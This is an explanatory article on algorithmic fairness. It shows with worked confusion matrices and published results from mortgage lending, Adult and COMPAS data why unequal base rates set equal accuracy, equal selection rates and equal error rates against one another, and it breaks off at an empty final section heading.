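# How different base rates between groups set equal accuracy against equal benefit in classification

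## What is a base rate, and how are accuracy and benefit measured for a group?

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded information about people to sort them into two classes. A bank can use one to predict which loan applicants will repay, and a court can use one to predict which defendants will commit another offence. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually belong to the class being predicted, such as the share of loan applicants who would repay. Base rates often differ between men and women or between ethnic groups. When they differ, a classifier that predicts at all well cannot treat the groups equally by every sensible measure, so someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up. Computer scientists and statisticians have studied this choice intensively since the mid-2010s as algorithmic fairness. Designers of educational tests had worked with similar criteria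 in the 1960s and 1970s.

Mortgage lending is a clear example. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, matched American loan applications to the later payment records of about 39 million mortgages taken out between 2004 and 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of the Black borrowers and 2.3% of the white borrowers had defaulted, meaning they had fallen at least 90 days behind. Lenders also turned Black applicants down considerably more often. When groups default at different rates, a lender who judges applicants only by their chance of repayment will usually approve a different share of each group. To approve equal shares, the lender will usually have to apply different standards to the groups.

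These default rates cover only people who got a mortgage. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the base rate among all applicants is unknown. Textbook examples avoid this problem by using an invented population in which every outcome is known. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank with 8,000 mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones. On-time repayment has a base rate of 33% among the experienced workers (2,000 repay on time) and 10% among the young workers (200 do). The base-rate gap, the absolute difference between the two rates, is 23 percentage points.

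### Labels, scores and the four outcomes

Each applicant has a true label, which is what the applicant would in fact do, and receives a decision, which is what the bank does. Both take the value 1 or 0, and the value 1 is the "positive". In the lending examples positive is good for the applicant: a positive label means that the person repays, and a positive decision means that the person gets the loan. (Whether recorded labels deserve to be called true is a separate matter; for now they count as correct.)

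Most classifiers first compute a score, usually an estimated probability that the label is positive. The bank sets a cut-off, and the decision is positive if the score is above it. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) illustrates this with an applicant given the name Alice, from a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, who wants 1,567 Deutschmarks to buy a television. The model estimated an 88% probability that her credit was good, so it classified her as a good risk, and her recorded credit was good.

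A cut-off of 50% produces the fewest mistakes when the probabilities are right. It is the sensible choice if both kinds of mistake cost the same, but in lending they rarely do. Suppose a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to someone with repayment probability *p* then makes money only if *p* is greater than 6 × (1 − *p*), which puts the cut-off at 6/7, or about 86%. Alice would still narrowly qualify for her television loan. With a higher cut-off, the bank lends to fewer people who default but refuses more people who would have repaid.

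There are four possible outcomes, depending on the label and the decision. A true positive is an applicant who gets the loan and repays it, and a false positive is one who gets it and defaults. A false negative is an applicant the bank refuses who would have repaid, and a true negative is one it refuses who would have defaulted. A confusion matrix is a table of the number of applicants with each outcome.

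The example used in all later sections has two groups, A and B, of 1,000 loan applicants each. In A, 500 would repay, and in B, 300 would, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. The same classifier approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would default. In B, for example, it approves 240 of the 300 people who would repay and 70 of the 700 who would default.

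| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the loan | 400 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 240 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) |
| Refused | 100 (false negatives) | 450 (true negatives) | 60 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

### Rates within one group

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. They differ mostly in their denominators, and much confusion comes from forgetting which denominator a measure uses. In the table below, TP, FP, FN and TN are the counts in the four cells, and N is the size of the group.

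| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 45% | 31% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 88.9% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 85% | 87% |
| Balanced error | (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2 | 15% | 15% |

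The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier labels positive, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share who get a loan among people who would default. The false negative rate is the share whom the bank refuses among people who would repay. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share who repay among people who get a loan. In group B, 70 of the 310 loans end in default, against 50 of 450 in group A, although a person who would default has the same 10% chance of approval in either group.

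Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier, because the share of wrong decisions is an average of the two error rates weighted by the size of each class:

share of wrong decisions = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For A this gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, and for B 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. Balanced error instead weights each rate by one half, so that repayers and defaulters count equally regardless of their numbers. It is 15% in both groups. Some papers, such as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), define balanced error as the sum of the two rates, which would make it 30% here.

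A balanced measure is useful because a useless classifier can still have high accuracy. A bank that refused everyone in group B would be right 70% of the time, yet its balanced error would be 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The invented bank of Bargh and colleagues is a less obvious case. At one setting, its classifier approves 30% of the people who repay and 30% of those who do not, in both age groups, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. Accuracy calculated from their counts is 57% for the experienced workers and 66% for the young ones. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the base rates, because most decisions are refusals, and refusals are more often right in a group where fewer people repay.

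### Equality between groups

*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "group benefit" for the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Equal benefit means this share is the same in every group. In the example, benefit is unequal because 45% of A and 31% of B get loans.

We can express the shortfall as a difference (14 points) or as a ratio (31/45, or 69%). Under US federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Elzayn and colleagues found that in mortgage lending, the approval rate for Black applicants has stayed above four-fifths of the white rate only in recent years.

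Zafar and colleagues also allow a narrower definition of group benefit, which counts only the people whose true label merits the favourable decision. Under this definition, benefit is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. That share is 80% in both A and B, so the inequality disappears. From here on, "group benefit" has the broad meaning unless a study uses the narrow one.

Equal accuracy requires the same share of correct decisions in every group. In the example, the shares differ by two percentage points, 85% against 87%. Equal error rates require every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, and the example was set up to meet this requirement exactly. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that covers only false negative rates, on the view that wrongly refusing a deserving applicant is the mistake that matters most.

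Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. A score is calibrated if 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% are truly positive, and likewise for every other value. Here, the score must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% means the same thing for members of A and B. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is equal positive predictive value across groups, usually called predictive parity. In the example, the groups' positive predictive values differ by more than eleven percentage points. The default rates of 8.3% and 2.3% among American borrowers are a comparison of the same kind, since they describe how loans turned out after approval.

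The literature has several names for each of these conditions.

| Name used here | What must be equal across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit | Share getting the favourable decision | Demographic parity, statistical parity, impact parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate |
| Equal accuracy | Share of correct decisions | Accuracy parity, overall accuracy equality |
| Equal error rates | False positive rate and false negative rate | Equalized odds, positive rate parity, conditional procedure accuracy equality |
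| Calibration | Share truly positive at each score | Test-fairness, equal calibration, predictive rate parity |

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) pointed out the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". For example, Verma and Rubin use "disparate mistreatment" as another name for equalized odds, whereas Zhao and colleagues use it for a violation of equal accuracy. It is therefore safer to rely on a paper's definition of a term than on the term alone.

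A classifier can pass some of these tests and fail others, so whether it seems to favour one group can depend on the measure. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on the German credit data and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. (The data contain no single women.) The model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so benefit was unequal. Among people with good credit, it wrongly predicted bad credit for 14% of each sex. Among people with bad credit, it wrongly predicted good credit for 70% of the men and 55% of the women. Positive predictive value was almost identical, at 73% for men and 74% for women.

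### When a positive is bad for the person

"Positive" is a coding convention, and a positive label can lead to an unfavourable decision. Suppose that A and B are groups of defendants, that a positive label means reoffending within two years, and that a judge detains everyone whom the classifier labels positive. The counts in the confusion matrices stay the same, but the selection rates of 45% and 31% are now detention rates. The group benefit is now the share who go free, which is 55% for A and 69% for B, so A has the smaller share of favourable decisions, although it had the larger share when positives were loans. A false positive, which in the lending case was a borrower who defaulted, is now a person in jail who would not have reoffended.

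Researchers can also code the same data in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues code reoffending as positive (1), while Zafar and colleagues code not reoffending as positive so that positive always means beneficial. One paper's false positive rate is therefore the other's false negative rate, and each base rate becomes its complement, so 52% becomes 48%. Accuracy, balanced error and the size of the base-rate gap are the same under either coding.

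### Two datasets: Adult and COMPAS

Those defendants come from the COMPAS dataset. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes COMPAS and Adult as the most popular datasets in the field, and *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) still uses both.

The Adult dataset is an extract from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. The task is to predict from facts such as education, occupation and working hours whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists 48,842 records, or 45,222 after cleaning. Zafar and colleagues report that 9,539 of the 30,527 men and 1,669 of the 14,695 women in the cleaned version earn more than $50,000, so the base rates are 31% and 11%. The people in the dataset are not applying for anything, so Zafar and colleagues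 assume that a prediction of high income is the favourable decision, as it would be if a lender relied on it. Accuracy figures on Adult should be compared with those of a classifier that labels everyone a low earner, which would be right for 75% of people overall and 89% of the women.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and it has long been disputed whether the tool is racially biased. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset of the same name, which covers defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The usual task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. In the version that Zafar and colleagues use, 52% of the 3,175 Black defendants and 39% of the 2,103 white defendants reoffended. The overall rate was 47%, so a classifier that gave everyone the same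 label would do little better than chance.

Papers use different versions of the COMPAS dataset, so their results are not always comparable. Le Quy and colleagues count 7,214 defendants in the raw file and 6,172 after cleaning. Keeping only Black and white defendants leaves 5,278, the number in Zafar and colleagues' data. Zhao and colleagues report base rates of 52.9% for Black defendants and 40.0% for white defendants, but they use all 6,172 people and report that 51.4% of them are Black. Their white group therefore has about 3,000 people, some 900 more than Zafar and colleagues found, so it probably includes everyone who is not Black.

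## Why do unequal base rates pull equal accuracy and equal benefit apart?

A classifier that predicts repayment well approves most of the people who would repay and few of those who would default. Its approval rate for a group is therefore close to the group's base rate, the share who would repay. If two groups have different base rates, good predictions will lead to different approval rates. To bring the approval rates together, a bank has to predict badly or override its predictions, and either way it makes mistakes. Arithmetic on the confusion matrix shows how many mistakes it must make and of which type.

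### What equal error rates imply for benefit and accuracy

In the example, both groups have a false negative rate (FNR) of 20% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, is 1 minus the FNR, here 80%. A group's selection rate combines the approvals of repayers with the approvals of defaulters:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

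TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so only the base rate differs. Subtracting B's selection rate from A's gives

gap in selection rates = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is 20 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 14 percentage points, the difference between 45% and 31%.

The factor TPR − FPR measures how well the decisions separate repayers from defaulters. It equals 1 minus twice the balanced error, so it is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. Better prediction in this sense widens the gap in benefit. If the bank bought better data and halved its error rates to 5% and 10%, the factor would rise from 0.7 to 0.85 and the gap in approvals from 14 to 17 percentage points.

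The factor cannot exceed 1, so under equal error rates the gap in selection rates never exceeds the base-rate gap. Zhao and colleagues count this in favour of equal error rates, because equalising them does not add to the inequality already in the labels. Classifiers with unequal error rates can greatly exaggerate that inequality. A bank that knew only each applicant's group, and set its cut-off at 40%, would approve everyone in A and nobody in B, turning a 20-point difference in repayment rates into a 100-point difference in approval rates.

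Under equal error rates, then, a small gap in selection rates is a sign of weak prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a minimum error from this. Let *p* be the base rate in the whole population. If the error rates are equal across groups, the share of wrong decisions is at least

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap)

In the example, 800 of the 2,000 applicants would repay, so *p* is 40% and the minimum overall error rate is 0.4 × (1 − 14/20) = 12%. The classifier's actual overall error rate is 14%. If the bank halved the selection gap to 7 points while keeping error rates equal across groups, it would get at least 26% of its decisions wrong.

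Accuracy follows the same pattern. A group's share of wrong decisions is likewise an average of two rates, FNR and FPR, weighted by the base rate. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives an identity that Zhao and colleagues derive:

gap in accuracy = base-rate gap × |FPR − FNR|

In the example, the accuracy gap is 20 × 0.1 = 2 points, the difference between 85% and 87%. Group B has the higher accuracy because it contains more defaulters, and the classifier misclassifies a smaller share of defaulters than of repayers. If the false positive and false negative rates were equal, the accuracy gap would vanish, however high those rates were.

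The table applies both identities to groups A and B. Each row is a classifier with equal error rates across the groups.

| Classifier | FPR | FNR | Selection rate, A and B | Gap | Accuracy, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 20% | 45%, 31% | 14 | 85%, 87% | 2 |
| Same FPR and FNR | 15% | 15% | 50%, 36% | 14 | 85%, 85% | 0 |
| Very cautious lender | 2% | 60% | 21%, 13.4% | 7.6 | 69%, 80.6% | 11.6 |
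| Perfect prediction | 0% | 0% | 50%, 30% | 20 | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| Lottery for 30% of each group | 30% | 70% | 30%, 30% | 0 | 50%, 58% | 8 |

Moving from the first row to the second closes the accuracy gap but leaves the benefit gap at 14 points. The cautious lender, who uses a high cut-off because defaults are expensive, has a smaller benefit gap but a much larger accuracy gap. A perfect classifier has equal accuracy and equal error rates, but its benefit gap is the full 20 points. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), which studies the trade-off between equal error rates and utility, defines fairness as equal error rates partly because a perfect classifier meets that definition. Only the lottery gives the groups equal benefit.

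### Why equal benefit and equal error rates leave only a lottery

The last row of the table illustrates a general result. If selection rates are equal, the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR) must be zero, so when base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. A person who would default then has the same chance of a loan as a person who would repay, so the decisions carry no information about repayment. The bank would do just as well choosing borrowers by lottery, or by the first letter of their surnames if surnames are unrelated to repayment.

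Bargh and colleagues prove this for two groups and illustrate it with their invented mortgage bank, where 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers repay on time. If the bank's classifier selects 70% of the people who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not, in both age groups, it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank can select 30% of each group, including 70% of the repayers in each, only if its false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. If it keeps the false positive rate at 30% in both groups and selects 35% of each, it selects only 45% of the experienced repayers and 80% of the young ones.

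The conflict is visible on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a fixed selection rate, a group's possible combinations form a straight line that slopes downwards, because the bank can approve more repayers only by approving fewer defaulters. The slope is 1 − 1/base rate, which is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young ones. Because the slopes differ, the two lines cross only once, where both rates equal the selection rate. That point is on the diagonal that represents pure chance, so the lines never meet above the diagonal, where useful classifiers lie.

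Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, are concerned that unequal base rates can make audits misleading. Auditors often have no true labels and can compare only selection rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends this comparison when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. But a classifier can have identical error rates in every group and still select the groups at different rates, or select them at equal rates while making more errors in one group. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise auditors to consider whether base rates differ before they interpret the result. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because an auditor without labels has to estimate the base rates from other sources.

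Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the result also holds beyond yes-or-no decisions, for scores and for any features that a model computes from a person's data. They credit the original incompatibility to a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. If the features have the same distribution in both groups overall, among positives, and among negatives, they are useless for prediction whenever base rates differ.

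A bank may be content with small gaps. For this case Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit that, for yes-or-no decisions, takes the following form in each group:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

Here the error-rate gap is the difference between the groups in true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR), whichever is larger. If the bank in the example allowed a selection gap and an error-rate gap of 5 points each, TPR − FPR could be at most 10/20 = 0.5 in either group. For example, the bank could approve 60% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters in a group, but not 80% and 10%, as the original classifier does.

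The limit is looser when base rates are closer together. In Adult, the base rates for men and women are 20 points apart, so the two permitted gaps must add up to about 10 points to keep TPR − FPR at 0.5. In COMPAS, where the base rates for Black and white defendants are 13 points apart, 6 to 7 points would be enough.

The conflict is also less strict when there are more than two possible labels. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) prove that a classifier can then have equal benefit and equal error rates and still carry some information. Suppose that borrowers can repay early, repay on schedule or default, and that groups A and B have the same default rate but A's members repay early more often. A classifier that only distinguishes defaulters from everyone else can have equal selection rates and equal error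 rates and still be useful, because the groups differ only in a respect that it ignores. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be exceedingly rare in practice. The differences between groups come from the population, while the pattern of errors depends on the model and even on the random numbers used in training, so there is no reason for the two to match.

### The least error that equal benefit allows

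If the bank gives up equal error rates and requires only equal benefit, it can use what it knows about repayment, but it still cannot avoid mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' shares of wrong decisions must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

It starts with a single group. The bank approves TP + FP people, and TP + FN people would repay. The difference between these numbers is FP − FN. The number of wrong decisions is FP + FN, which is at least as large as the difference between FP and FN in either direction. Dividing by the size of the group gives

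|selection rate − base rate| ≤ share of wrong decisions

If 50% of a group would repay their loans and the bank approves 40% of the group, at least 10% of its decisions about that group must be wrong.

Now take both groups, and let *s* be the selection rate that they share. On a number line, the distance from A's base rate to B's base rate cannot be longer than the route that goes through *s*. Each leg of that route is the distance between a selection rate and a base rate, and the inequality for a single group applies to it:

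base-rate gap ≤ |A's base rate − *s*| + |*s* − B's base rate| ≤ (share wrong in A) + (share wrong in B)

Because the two groups' shares of wrong decisions sum to at least the base-rate gap, at least one share must be half the gap or more. For A and B, the shares must sum to at least 20 percentage points, so at least 10% of the decisions must be wrong in at least one group.

The proof uses only counts, so it applies to every possible classifier. The bank cannot avoid the limit by collecting more data, using group membership or setting a different cut-off for each group.

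No higher limit would be correct, because some classifiers reach this one exactly. Zhao and Gordon show this with an extreme case in which everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative. The base-rate gap is then 100 points. A classifier that gives everybody the same label is wrong about all of one group and none of the other, so the errors also sum to 100 points. The same is true of smaller gaps. Suppose that the bank knew exactly who would repay, approved the same share of A and B, and otherwise made as few mistakes as it could:

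| Selection rate in both groups | Share wrong in A | Share wrong in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 35% | 15% | 5% | 20 points |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |

The sum stays at its minimum for every selection rate between the two base rates and rises outside that range. Within the range, the bank's choice determines only which group has the errors.

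That choice can go badly for a small group. Zhao and Gordon point out that their sum weights both groups equally regardless of size, whereas a bank is more likely to look at its overall error. Suppose B made up a tenth of the applicants. If the bank approved 50% of each group, 2% of its decisions would be wrong, and if it approved 30% of each, 18% would be. To make the fewest mistakes, the bank would therefore approve 50%, the larger group's base rate, and every mistake would concern a member of B. These mistakes would be loans to people who then default. If a positive label meant detention, the mistakes would instead be jailing people who would not have reoffended.

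When benefit is only roughly equal, the minimum falls by the size of the remaining gap:

(share wrong in A) + (share wrong in B) ≥ base-rate gap − selection gap

The proof is almost the same, except that the two selection rates can now differ, and the selection gap accounts for part of the difference between the base rates. If the bank tolerated a selection gap of 5 points, the error rates in A and B would have to sum to at least 15 points. Under the four-fifths rule, a bank with perfect knowledge could approve 50% of A and 40% of B. It would make no mistakes in A and get 10% wrong in B, so the rule would halve the minimum. At a selection gap of 20 points, the minimum is zero because the bank can approve exactly those who would repay.

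These figures don't estimate how much accuracy a real lender would lose by equalising benefit. The classifier in the example is wrong about 15% of A and 13% of B, or 28 points in total, although its selection rates are far from equal. That total is already above the 20-point minimum, so the minimum doesn't show that equalising the rates would make the classifier less accurate. Similarly, on the Adult dataset, Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network already had error rates for men and women that summed to 27.5 points, against a base-rate gap of about 20. The theorem rules out very accurate classifiers with equal benefit, but only experiments can show how equalising benefit affects the accuracy of mediocre ones.

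Requiring equal error rates as well as equal benefit lowers accuracy much further. With perfect knowledge, the bank could get 90% of its decisions about A and B right if it only had to equalise benefit. If it also had to equalise error rates, it could do no better than refuse everyone, which is the right decision for 60% of the 2,000 applicants.

### How accuracy and benefit can both be equal

In the 40% row of the table above, benefit is equal and so is accuracy. These are the counts:

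| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the loan | 400 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| Refused | 100 | 500 | 0 | 600 |

The bank approves 400 people in each group and makes the correct decision for 900 people in each. Equal accuracy and equal benefit are therefore compatible, even though the base rates differ by 20 points. But because of that difference, the bank cannot provide equal benefit and also exceed 90% accuracy in both groups.

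The errors, however, are of opposite types. The bank refuses 100 people in A who would have repaid, and lends to 100 people in B who default. People who would repay have a one-in-five chance of refusal in A and no chance of it in B. People who would default have a one-in-seven chance of getting a loan in B and no chance in A. Whether a bank should accept this difference is an ethical question that someone looking only at accuracy and approval rates would miss.

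The imbalance does not depend on perfect knowledge. As a share of the group, false positives minus false negatives always equals the selection rate minus the base rate. False positives plus false negatives is the share of wrong decisions. Adding the two equations and halving the result gives

false positives as a share of the group = (share wrong + selection rate − base rate) / 2

If accuracy and benefit are equal, only the base rate on the right-hand side of the formula differs between groups. False positives must then be more common in B by half the base-rate gap, and false negatives must be more common in A by the same amount. For every 1,000 people in each group, the bank approves 100 more defaulters in B than in A and refuses 100 more repayers in A than in B, at any level of accuracy. This is true even of a coin toss, which approves 350 defaulters in B and 250 in A because B has more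 defaulters. A coin toss gives equal benefit, equal accuracy and equal error rates, but once the decisions carry any information about who will repay, equal benefit also makes the error rates unequal.

Zhao and Gordon suggest that pursuing equal benefit can help equalise accuracy. Many methods for equal benefit convert each person's data into a "fair representation", a set of features that has the same distribution in both groups. They prove that the accuracy gap between the groups is at most the sum of three quantities: how unpredictable outcomes are within the two groups, how far apart the groups' feature distributions are, and how often the best decision rule for one group disagrees with the best rule for the other. A fair representation reduces the second quantity to zero. If outcomes are also predictable and the two best rules are nearly the same, accuracy must be nearly equal.

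Two groups with different base rates cannot have the same features, the same best rule and fully predictable outcomes all at once. The sum of the three quantities is never smaller than the base-rate gap, so for A and B the theorem cannot guarantee an accuracy gap of less than 20 points. A fair representation may still bring accuracies closer together in practice, but this theorem gives little reason to expect it when the base-rate gap is large.

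*Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined which of seven criteria, including equal benefit and equal accuracy, a classifier can satisfy together when there are two groups and two labels. It found twelve combinations to which no other criterion can be added. Seven of these contain two criteria and five contain three, so at least four of the seven criteria always go unmet. The later *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* reports the same count.

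### Why equal accuracy is not equal skill

One advantage of equal accuracy is that a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are. Equal accuracy is harder to interpret when the classifier is imperfect, because outcomes are easier to guess in some groups than in others. For example, a bank that refuses everyone makes the correct decision for 50% of group A and 70% of group B.

As a result, a classifier can be equally accurate in both groups and still fail to distinguish people who would repay from people who would default in one of them. Suppose that the bank refuses every applicant in B. In A, it approves 350 of the 500 people who would repay and 150 of the 500 who would default. Its accuracy is 70% in both groups, but its balanced error is 30% in A and 50% in B, and it lends to half of A and nobody in B. Grazioso and colleagues warn against relying on equal accuracy alone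 because it restricts the total number of errors in each group but not their type.

Unequal accuracy can be just as misleading. In the original example, compared with guessing the majority label, the classifier reduces the share of wrong decisions from 50% to 15% in A but only from 30% to 13% in B. Its accuracy is still higher in B, at 87% compared with 85% in A, which might suggest that it works better for B. Its balanced error is 15% in both groups. The bank could make accuracy equal by getting 20 more decisions wrong in B, but that would not help anyone in A.

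## How much accuracy does equal benefit cost on real data?

A bank can approve equal shares of two groups with the least loss of accuracy by keeping its best estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying and giving each group its own cut-off. The size of the loss depends on the base-rate gap and on how many applicants have probabilities close to the cut-off. Measured losses on real data range from zero to about 16 percentage points, but the largest partly reflect a change in what the classifier was optimised for.

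### One probability, two cut-offs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that separate cut-offs for each group are the best possible rule under equal selection rates. Suppose the bank has to approve 38% of each group. It gets the most repayers by approving the 38% of each group with the highest probabilities of repaying, which amounts to setting a cut-off for each group. The bank can then compare every possible share and keep the best one. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right and that the bank may use group membership.

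In the running example, the classifier approves 450 of the 1,000 applicants in A and 310 of the 1,000 in B. Suppose it uses a cut-off of 50% for everyone. To approve 38% of each group, the bank must refuse the 70 weakest applicants it had approved in A and accept the 70 strongest it had refused in B. If those 70 people in A each have a 60% chance of repaying, refusing them turns away 42 repayers and avoids 28 defaults, so the bank makes 14 more mistakes. If the 70 people in B each have a 40% chance, accepting them adds 42 defaults and 28 good loans, for another 14 mistakes. Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 84.6%.

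A second bank could start with the same confusion matrices, and therefore the same base rates, selection rates and error rates, but have fewer borderline applicants. Suppose the 70 people in A have an 80% chance of repaying and the 70 in B a 20% chance. Each change now adds 42 mistakes, so equal benefit lowers accuracy to 81.8%, a drop three times as large as the first bank's.

With a cut-off of 50%, reversing the decision about a person with repayment probability *p* adds |2*p* − 1| mistakes on average. That is 0.2 for someone at 60% or 40%, and 0.6 for someone at 80% or 20%. Summing this over everyone whose probability lies between the old cut-off and the new one gives the total number of added mistakes. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) derived the general version, in which the loss from each reversed decision is proportional to the distance between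 the person's probability and the original cut-off. If many people are close to the cut-off, a small shift reverses enough decisions to equalise benefit, and each reversal adds few mistakes. A bank that predicts more confidently has fewer people near the cut-off, so it has to move its cut-offs further.

Requiring equal benefit can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with two invented populations of defendants that have the same average risk. Risk varies more in one population, so more of its members are above a high cut-off, and a judge who uses the same cut-off for everyone detains more of them.

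The bank must also decide how far to move each cut-off. If it starts from 50% and wants as few mistakes as possible, the answer for two groups is

A's cut-off = 1/2 + *t* / (2 × A's share of applicants)

B's cut-off = 1/2 − *t* / (2 × B's share of applicants)

where the bank raises *t* from zero until the selection rates match. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use an equivalent formula, and *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift. In the example each group's share is one half and *t* is 0.1, which gives cut-offs of 60% and 40%. If B made up only a tenth of the applicants, its cut-off would move nine times as far as A's. At *t* = 0.06, for instance, the cut-offs would be 53% for A and 20% for B. Changing the selection rate of a small group by one point affects few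 people, so the bank loses little overall even when each of those decisions is a bad one.

Separate cut-offs have a drawback that accuracy does not measure. With cut-offs of 60% for A and 40% for B, the bank refuses a member of A who has a 55% chance of repaying and lends to a member of B who has a 45% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, which is itself a common idea of equality.

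A bank that is not allowed to use group membership can still approximate separate cut-offs. Menon and Williamson show that the best rule then sets each applicant's cut-off according to how likely they are to belong to each group, estimated from the rest of their file. An applicant whose file resembles those of group B gets a lower cut-off, even if they don't belong to B.

### The frontier between performance and fairness

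Few decision-makers insist on exact equality, and most want to know how much performance they must give up for each reduction in the gap. The best available rules form a Pareto frontier, where no rule can be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, worked out the shape of this frontier when every possible decision rule is allowed, including rules that use group membership or chance.

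Wilms and Heitz proved that every rule on the frontier applies one cut-off per group to the probability of a positive label. This holds for partial as well as full equality, and for any single fairness score computed from the groups' average benefits. It does not cover requirements that combine several scores, such as equal error rates. A method that alters the training data or adds a penalty during training cannot beat the frontier if it uses the same information about each person. They also showed that once the decision-maker's aims and the fairness score are fixed, the frontier's position depends only on how probabilities are distributed within each group. An auditor could therefore estimate the frontier by trying every pair of cut-offs on a fine grid, without building a good model of individuals.

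When fairness means equal selection rates, the best rule always favours people with higher probabilities, but under other definitions it may not. In an invented medical case, a positive decision means treatment, which benefits sick patients and harms healthy ones through side effects. Wilms and Heitz score treatment as +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, so treatment benefits a patient on average only if their probability of illness is above 50%. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so the best single cut-off is a probability of one third.

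One group benefits more under that cut-off. To narrow the gap, the frontier rules raise the cut-off for the worse-off group, which spares people who are probably healthy from treatment. They also lower it for the better-off group until everyone in that group is treated. To narrow the gap further, they withhold treatment from the members of the better-off group who are *most* likely to be sick. This achieves equality partly by harming the better-off group. A rule on the frontier can still be indefensible, so a decision-maker should look at whom it treats as well as its two scores.

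On the Adult dataset, Wilms and Heitz compared separate cut-offs for each group with an existing training method that balances accuracy against the selection gap. They fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 records without the group attribute and tested 10,000 pairs of cut-offs on 40,222 other records. The separate cut-offs gave better combinations of accuracy and equality than the training method. At a selection gap of 5 points, the training method had in effect learned to approximate separate cut-offs, even though it had no access to the group attribute. Banning the use of that attribute may therefore not stop a system from applying different standards to different groups.

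These proofs concern true probabilities, but real classifiers have only estimates, so better training may still help. Sakata and Fukuchi trained a model to move people's scores towards the cut-offs that give exact equality. Misclassifying people near those cut-offs reduces accuracy the most, and the bank gets their decisions right again as soon as it tolerates a small gap. The method clearly improved the trade-off on two datasets of face photographs, compared with separate cut-offs on an ordinary model. On Adult and COMPAS, the average improvement was smaller than the variation between runs of the ordinary method.

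### Measurements on Adult and in Broward County

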